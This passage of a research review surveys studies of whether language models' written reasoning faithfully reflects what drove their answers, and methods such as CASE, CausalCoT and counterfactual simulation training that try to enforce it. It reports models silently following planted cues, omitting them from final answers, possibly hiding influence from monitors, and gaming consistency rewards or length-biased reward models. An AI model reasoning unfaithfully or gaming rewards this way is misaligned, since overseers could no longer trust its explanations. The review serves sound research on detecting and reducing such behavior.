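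The silent rate is the share of all answers that follow the cue without recording the decision to do so. If half the answers follow the cue and 40% of those record the decision, the silent rate is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. The silent rate was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for cues from tools than for cues from users.

Part of this difference could come from answers that matched the user's preference by coincidence. Gema and colleagues kept only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue, but such a model may still take the user's side for other reasons. With a weaker cue, these coincidences would make up a larger share of the matches, and the reasoning would not be expected to mention a cue that had no effect. Answers matched the preference 58% of the time when the user's message stated it directly and 43% of the time when the model had to infer it from a tool result, so the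 cues may well have differed in strength. But this is unlikely to explain a gap as large as OLMo's.

### Questions asked in reverse

Planted cues are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. They asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and separately whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered "no" to the question about the river in 198 of 200 responses. One of those responses gave the reason that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. But the model also answered "no" to the reversed question in 126 of 200 responses, in one case on the grounds that "south of" had no practical meaning for places so far apart.

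They asked 15 models 4,834 such pairs of questions, with 10 responses to each question, and counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- Accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points. For the river and the salt flat, it was 99% and 37%.
- Across all questions of that type, the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5%.
- The question with lower accuracy was one whose right answer went against this lean.

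GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13%. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget had 0.04%, or two pairs. These rates aren't comparable with the 39% and 25% from Anthropic's test, which counts only answers that a cue changed. The rates here are out of all pairs, including the great majority that the model answered consistently.

The lowest rates are also hard to distinguish from zero, since Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the data may still be ambiguous. Claude's rate was low partly because it sometimes declined to answer. With a larger thinking budget, it declined less often and contradicted itself slightly more.

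The model might contradict itself in this way because different wording leads it to recall different facts, such as two release dates for the same film. The contradiction therefore doesn't prove that the model chose "no" first and then looked for an argument. In the typical model, about half of the unfaithful pairs involved only inconsistent facts. But in about 18%, the model used the same facts with a different argument, which is much harder to explain by recall. In those cases, the model doesn't apply its stated argument consistently, though the test doesn't show what decided the answer instead.

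### One response under two prompts

A suggestion can also change how a model describes a situation without changing its final answer. Behavioral counterfactuals can detect this. These are the fixed-response comparisons that Im and colleagues used to study the effect of suggesting that a story's author was in the wrong. At each position t in the response, the researchers calculated

difference at t = KL( next token without the suggestion ‖ next token with the suggestion )

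The model computes these probabilities without sampling, so the differences come from the suggestion and need no correction for chance.

To locate the influence, Im and colleagues trained a small network to edit the model's activations at a middle layer so that the model's next-token probabilities would match those under the other prompt. For the DeepSeek model, these edits removed 47.8% of the difference. A version trained to reproduce the activations themselves removed only 20.4%, even though it matched the activations better. They then removed individual edits to see which words each one affected.

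In one story, a passenger complained about a delay in front of the flight attendants. An edit at a single indentation, which imitated removing the suggestion, made Gemma more likely to criticize the attendants' "behavior" or "handling" than their "service". In another story, patching activations in the original model made it more likely to write that the author felt "guilt" after an apology rather than "suspicious". Someone who read only the finished response could not tell that the suggestion had affected these words.

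The earlier finding that only 4 of 500 Gemma responses acknowledged the suggestion covers all responses, including those in which the verdict did not change. Gemma's accuracy fell by only 3.6 points, so most of its verdicts probably stayed the same, and the paired-prompt test would have left those cases out.

### Omission, lack of access or concealment

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that many of these omissions occur simply because a short text can't list everything that influenced an answer. They had models answer the same question repeatedly with a cue, and measured the chance that at least one of several responses mentioned the cue. When the cue was the professor's opinion, the chance was close to 90% with 16 responses from Gemma-3-4B.

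The figure is less impressive than it sounds because it rises with more attempts for any model that sometimes mentions the cue. A model that mentions the cue in only 13% of its responses has a 1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 responses. The result shows that Gemma can mention the cue, but doesn't explain why Gemma usually omits it.

Their mediation analysis is better evidence. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the cued answer given prompt x and reasoning c, and let x′ and c′ be the prompt with the cue and the reasoning written in response to it. They compared two effects:

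- Direct effect: p(x′, c) − p(x, c), which adds the cue and keeps the original reasoning.
- Indirect effect: p(x, c′) − p(x, c), which replaces the reasoning and leaves the cue out.

For reasoning that didn't mention the professor, the indirect effect was positive for all three small models on all three question sets. Some of the cue's influence therefore passed through the reasoning, although this may have happened just because the reasoning ended by stating the cued answer, which the model then copied. Some of this reasoning may have mentioned the professor, because the language model that checked for mentions found only 31% of the mentions that people found.

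Even if this reasoning influences the answer, a reader who sees only an argument for Hohokam can't tell that the model would have chosen Mississippian without the professor. Barez and colleagues agree with Zaman and Srivastava that cue tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but still consider any notable amount of it dangerous.

A model may also fail to mention what changed its answer because it lacks access to that information. The professor's opinion is in its prompt, but the model has no second run without the opinion for comparison, so it may be unable to detect that its answer would have been different. Chua and Evans's judge required the model to describe the opinion's effect on its answer. The probes described earlier could partly predict from a model's activations whether its answer depended on a hint, so some of the information exists inside the model, but the model may be unable to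 report it.

Lack of access to what influenced an answer can't explain every omission. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If it were unable to report hints, it should have done badly on both. A tendency to comment mainly on things that seem wrong fits better, and would also fit Young's own results, where models acknowledged 79.4% of cues that came from unauthorized access to the answers but only 35.5% of cues presented as the model's own previous answer.

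It is harder to show that a model is concealing a cue's influence. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that cues had changed. For 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the cue in its thinking but not in its final answer, and for 11.8% it mentioned the cue in neither. Young found a similar gap and describes it as systematic suppression. But Young told the model to select exactly one answer, so the model may have left the cue out of its final answer just because it was following instructions.

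Gema and colleagues told models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning. If a model was hiding a cue's influence, this warning might make it hide the influence more. The warning changed the gap in silent rates between tool and user cues by at most 7 points, narrowing it in some models and widening it in others. Gema and colleagues say their results don't show deliberate concealment.

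They also asked models to name the source of every relevant piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer. The gap narrowed in seven of the 15 models and widened in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because models had become more likely to follow users' cues without mentioning them. If models left cues out only because nobody had asked about them, the instruction should have helped a lot, so this doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, unless these models are also bad at following the instruction.

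## Can models be trained or built so that answers follow from their reasoning?

Telling models to explain how each piece of information shaped their answers had mixed results. Developers can instead change the training or the computation. RLVR doesn't reliably make answers depend on written reasoning, but other methods aim at particular arrows in the causal graph:

| Method | Arrow it acts on |
|---|---|
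| Train on altered reasoning and the answer it implies | Strengthens Reasoning → Answer |
| Hide the question while the model answers | Removes Question → Answer |
| Show each step only the results it needs | Removes arrows between unrelated steps |
| Reward reasoning that predicts answers to altered questions | Keeps Cue → Answer, but makes the reasoning report it |
| Change a fact, undo the change and compare answers | Strengthens Facts in the question → Answer |
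| Make rewards insensitive to length | Removes Length → Reward |

### Hiding the question from the answer

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, combine the first two methods. They call reasoning faithful if the question affects the answer only through the reasoning, which is the causal chain that Bao and colleagues considered ideal. Their training uses four kinds of example:

- a question with correct reasoning and the right answer
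- the same question with reasoning that leads to a wrong answer, and that wrong answer
- the question plus a false cue from an "MIT professor", with the correct reasoning and right answer
- the correct reasoning and right answer without the question

Only the ordinary examples train the model to write reasoning. The other examples train it only to give the answer, so it learns to follow false reasoning without learning to produce it.

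During inference, an attention mask stops the answer's tokens from attending directly to the question's tokens. The model can still read the question while it reasons and the options when it answers. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on 500 school science questions from ARC-Easy. The middle columns show how often the answer changed when Wang and colleagues replaced one part of the text.

| Version | Accuracy | Dots replace the reasoning | Different reasoning | Different question, same reasoning | Overall score |
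|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.2% | 4.2% | 96.2% | 35.8% | 0.165 |
| Training only | 94.6% | 7.8% | 99.4% | 23.0% | 0.217 |
| Mask only | 93.4% | 61.0% | 96.8% | 1.8% | 0.627 |
| Both | 94.4% | 63.6% | 97.6% | 0.2% | 0.646 |

The overall score combines these three measures with a truncation test. Across three models and four sets of questions, CASE scored 37% higher on average than the best competing method for each combination. But nearly all of the reported gain comes from the mask, which the competing methods didn't have. On the harder ARC-Challenge questions, the mask without any training scored 0.630, compared with 0.565 for the best competing method.

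The mask also makes a high score almost automatic. If dots replace the reasoning and the model can't look back at the question, it has little information except the options, so its answer will often change. The mask changes the model's causal graph, but a higher score doesn't show that the model reasons differently. It could still choose an answer as it reads the question, write an argument for that answer and copy the conclusion.

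Some information about the question also gets past the mask. The model computes its activations at the reasoning tokens while it can see the question, and the answer can draw on those activations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this route, and one of their own results suggests that it matters. On true-or-false questions, they tried masking the whole question. Substituting a different question while keeping the reasoning then changed 65% of the answers, compared with 22.6% without a mask. They attribute the increase to the model no longer knowing which statement to judge. But a model that guessed between two options would change its answer at most half the time on average, so the new question was probably still affecting the answer. (Their main experiments mask only 80% of these questions.)

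Deleting the question before the model answers would close this route, because the model would have only the written text. In a comparison on ARC-Easy, deletion had an overall score of 0.374, well below the mask's 0.646. Strangely, even with deletion, substituting a different question changed 20.2% of answers, although the model should no longer have been able to see any question. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that masking is better than deletion.

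CASE averaged 74.9% accuracy, about the same as the best competitors, and took 4.55 seconds to answer an ARC-Easy question instead of 3.14. On question sets it had not trained on, its overall score averaged 0.650, compared with 0.366 for the original models. However, the mask works the same way on any set, so this result is weak evidence that the training carries over.

CASE also would not prevent a cue from changing the reasoning. If the professor's opinion led the model to write a false claim about the Hohokam, an answer based on that claim would still meet CASE's definition of faithfulness.

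### Showing each step only what it needs

*Causal Chain of Thought* (Gjoreski, 2026) applies a similar restriction to every step, without training. Its method, CausalCoT, splits a problem into a graph of small sub-questions. The model answers each one in a separate context that contains only the results that sub-question directly depends on.

For the problem of adding 17 and 25 and doubling the result, the graph could have two sub-questions, one for 17 + 25 and one for twice that sum. When the model answers the second, it is given 42 but not 17, 25 or the original problem. If someone changes 42 to 43, the model should therefore answer 86.

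Across a range of reasoning tasks, CausalCoT raised causal sensitivity, the degree to which later predictions respond to changes in a step, by an average of 12 percentage points over the strongest baseline, and by up to 21 points. Gjoreski describes its accuracy as competitive. As with CASE's mask, some of this gain follows from the design, because a step can't use information it never receives. The gain is still useful in practice, because someone who finds a mistake in one step can correct it, and the correction will pass predictably through the later steps.

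Separate contexts also avoid the leak through activations, because each step receives only text. The graph is the weak point. Whatever writes the sub-questions must read the whole problem, and could reveal a result by writing "double 42" before any step has calculated the 42. If the graph leaves out a parent, the model has to guess at the step that needs it. Arithmetic is easy to split into steps, but it's less clear how to divide a legal or ethical judgment into steps that don't require the rest of the case.

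An older prompting method is also named CausalCoT. Its prompt, given in *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025), guides a model through a causal question in six steps, from extracting the causal graph to calculating the answer. The method organizes the reasoning but doesn't hide anything from later steps.

### Following its own mistakes

Forcing a model's answer to depend on its written reasoning also makes the model follow its own mistakes. For example, if one step wrongly gives 43 and the next step doubles it, a model that can read the original problem might detect the error. CausalCoT's model can't, because its doubling step receives only the 43. CASE even trains models on false reasoning paired with false answers.

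Making a model's answers follow from its written reasoning can reduce accuracy, depending on how often the model would otherwise have recovered from errors in that reasoning. *Fragile Thoughts* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) inserted errors into reasoning about math problems and had 13 models continue from there. Small models lost 50–60% of their accuracy after a wrong calculation, and larger models lost much less. Small models therefore have less accuracy to lose from a method that makes them follow their written reasoning. Capable reasoning models could lose more, since those that von Recum and colleagues tested recovered from nearly all wrong steps.

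CASE's results give a rough estimate of how much accuracy one small model loses with the mask. With training but no mask, Llama-3.1-8B got 88.8% of ARC-Challenge questions right. Adding the mask reduced this to 86.8%, or ten fewer right answers out of 500. On ARC-Easy, the results differed by one question.

The mask probably does so little harm because the model can still correct itself in writing, by rereading the question and adding "wait, 17 + 25 is 42" before it answers. It can no longer correct the error silently in the final answer, but a reader couldn't have followed that correction anyway. CausalCoT is stricter because the doubling step can't check the sum. A designer could add a sub-question that takes 17, 25 and 42 as input and checks the sum.

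The bigger danger is in rewarding dependence for its own sake. Khanzadeh counted an agent as unfaithful when it rejected a false step and kept its original answer. Training against that measure would teach agents to accept false steps. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning*, make a similar point about a system that helps a model reconsider its answers. One part of the system writes altered versions of a case, such as a patient's record without a scan result, and the model then answers the original case again. The effect on accuracy is

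gain = share of answers that go from wrong to right − share that go from right to wrong

Han and colleagues reward corrected answers and right answers that stay right, and penalize all other outcomes. A reward for any changed answer would also count new errors as successes. If 12 of 100 answers go from wrong to right and 9 go from right to wrong, accuracy rises by 3 points, but all 21 changes would be rewarded. Their method requires knowing the right answers during training. The reward trains only the part that writes the altered cases, so the model that answers gets better context but doesn't learn a new way to reason.

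### Reasoning that predicts other answers

A model can also keep its direct arrow from a cue to the answer, as long as its reasoning reports the cue's effect. This is the aim of Counterfactual Simulation Training, which Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested on models with up to 235 billion parameters. With cues, it works as follows:

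1. The model answers a two-option question with a cue and again without it.
2. A second language model, the simulator, reads the question with the cue, the model's reasoning and its answer. It predicts what the model answered without the cue.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence. It gets up to ten attempts to make the simulator's prediction right.
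4. Training makes the reasoning that led to right predictions more likely and the reasoning that led to wrong ones less likely.

In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's donut and says she thinks it wasn't. The model gave the same answer before and after training, but explained it differently. Before training, it mentioned her opinion but argued that eating the donut was a minor matter. After training, it wrote that it would have called the act unacceptable, but would adjust its answer to match her view.

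Hase and Potts measure success by

score = √(share of real influences detected × share of other cases correctly cleared)

Cues held out from training changed the answers of gpt-oss-120b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, only 16% of the time. A simulator that never reported an influence would therefore be right in 84% of those cases, but it would score 0 on this measure, the same score it would get for always reporting one.

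gpt-oss-120b's scores rose by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. On SNLI, the simulator detected 87% of the cue's real influences after training, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. For Qwen3-235B, training beat the best prompt by 25 points, even though one of the prompts described the test. Accuracy usually fell by 1–2 points, perhaps because the training didn't reward right answers.

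These gains are better evidence of a lasting change than CASE's score, because they carried over to new cues and new sets of questions. On held-out cues, Qwen3-235B's score rose from 35% to 70%. Training a smaller model on one set of questions raised its scores on three others by 28 to 47 points.

The improvement was small for cues that point away from an option, for example by marking it as incorrect in a fake code comment. Training raised Qwen3-235B's score on these cues only from 53% to 57%, even though they changed its answers almost as often as ordinary cues, which favor an option. A model with general insight into its own decisions should have been able to report both kinds, so it seems more likely that the training taught it to recognize and report one kind of influence.

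Hase and Potts also trained models on more general changes, such as asking which option is least likely instead of most likely, but the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four sets of questions, a simulator that saw the answer but not the reasoning also improved, so the model's answers had become more predictable without its reasoning becoming more informative. Training on cues didn't help with these general changes, nor did training on general changes help with cues.

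### Changing a fact and changing it back

The direct arrow from question to answer isn't always a fault, since a model should respond to the facts in a question. *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it does so consistently, using a three-step method called double counterfactual consistency. Suppose a baker fills 3 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 20. How many are left?

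1. The model answers the original question: 3 × 12 − 20 = 16.
2. It changes a fact and answers again. With 4 trays, the answer is 4 × 12 − 20 = 28.
3. It undoes the change and answers once more. With 3 trays again, the answer is 16.

The first and third answers match, so the model passes. If it had not undone the change, it would have answered 28 and failed.

A model that consistently calculates 3 × 12 as 32 would answer 12 both times and also pass. Lin and colleagues consider this an advantage because they want to measure causal reasoning separately from accuracy. A more serious problem is that the test never checks the second answer. A model could write 30 instead of 28 and still pass by copying 16 from its first answer.

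They use the test to compare models, to filter answers, and as a training reward. The filter resamples the whole response until the first and third answers agree. This took 3.97 attempts on average, or about 12 answers per question, because each attempt includes three answers.

The filter and the reward both helped most models on math problems with an added condition or irrelevant information. Qwen models did worse on the problems with irrelevant information, apparently because the worked examples in the prompt disrupted their usual way of reasoning, but improved when Lin and colleagues gave instructions without examples. On altered programming problems, Llama models improved and the others got worse. On ordinary GSM8K problems, the method added little or nothing to the effect of worked examples. Lin and colleagues attribute this to models having memorized that set.

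The gains from the filter don't establish that the models reason more causally, because neither baseline (the plain model and the model with two worked examples) could resample its answers. An answer that a model gives twice is more likely to be right even when the question hasn't changed, so a fairer baseline would resample until two answers to the original question agreed.

Lin and colleagues warn that a model rewarded for passing the test may learn to pass it by simply making its first and third answers match, and they stop training early to limit this. Using three separate requests and passing only each step's answer to the next is safer but takes more computation. The reward also trains the model on the same questions it then has to answer, though without their right answers, so its gains don't show that a better way of reasoning carries over to new tasks.

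### Rewards that ignore length

Fokoué notes that a reward model can learn to favor length, bullet points and a confident tone, and that a language model trained on its scores then learns to write that way. Causal reward modeling tries to remove the causal effect of such features on the reward by requiring the reward to stay the same when only those features change.

One way to do this is to average over the feature, as in back-door adjustment:

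adjusted reward = Σ (reward for this content at length z) × P(length = z)

Suppose a reward model gives these scores, and half of all answers are long:

| Content | Long | Short | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 9 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Wrong | 7 | 4 | 5.5 |

Before the adjustment, a long wrong answer scores 7 and a short right one scores 6. After the adjustment, a right answer scores 7.5 and a wrong one 5.5, regardless of length.

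Fokoué justifies the formula by treating the irrelevant features as confounders, but elsewhere describes length and formatting as mediators between an answer and its predicted rating. If length is a mediator, averaging over it also removes good effects, as it did with the helpful reviews. For example, an answer may be longer because it includes a step the reader needs.

The benefit should carry over to new topics where people have the same bias towards long answers, but it won't extend to features that nobody listed. For example, a language model trained on a reward that ignores length could still learn to flatter the user.
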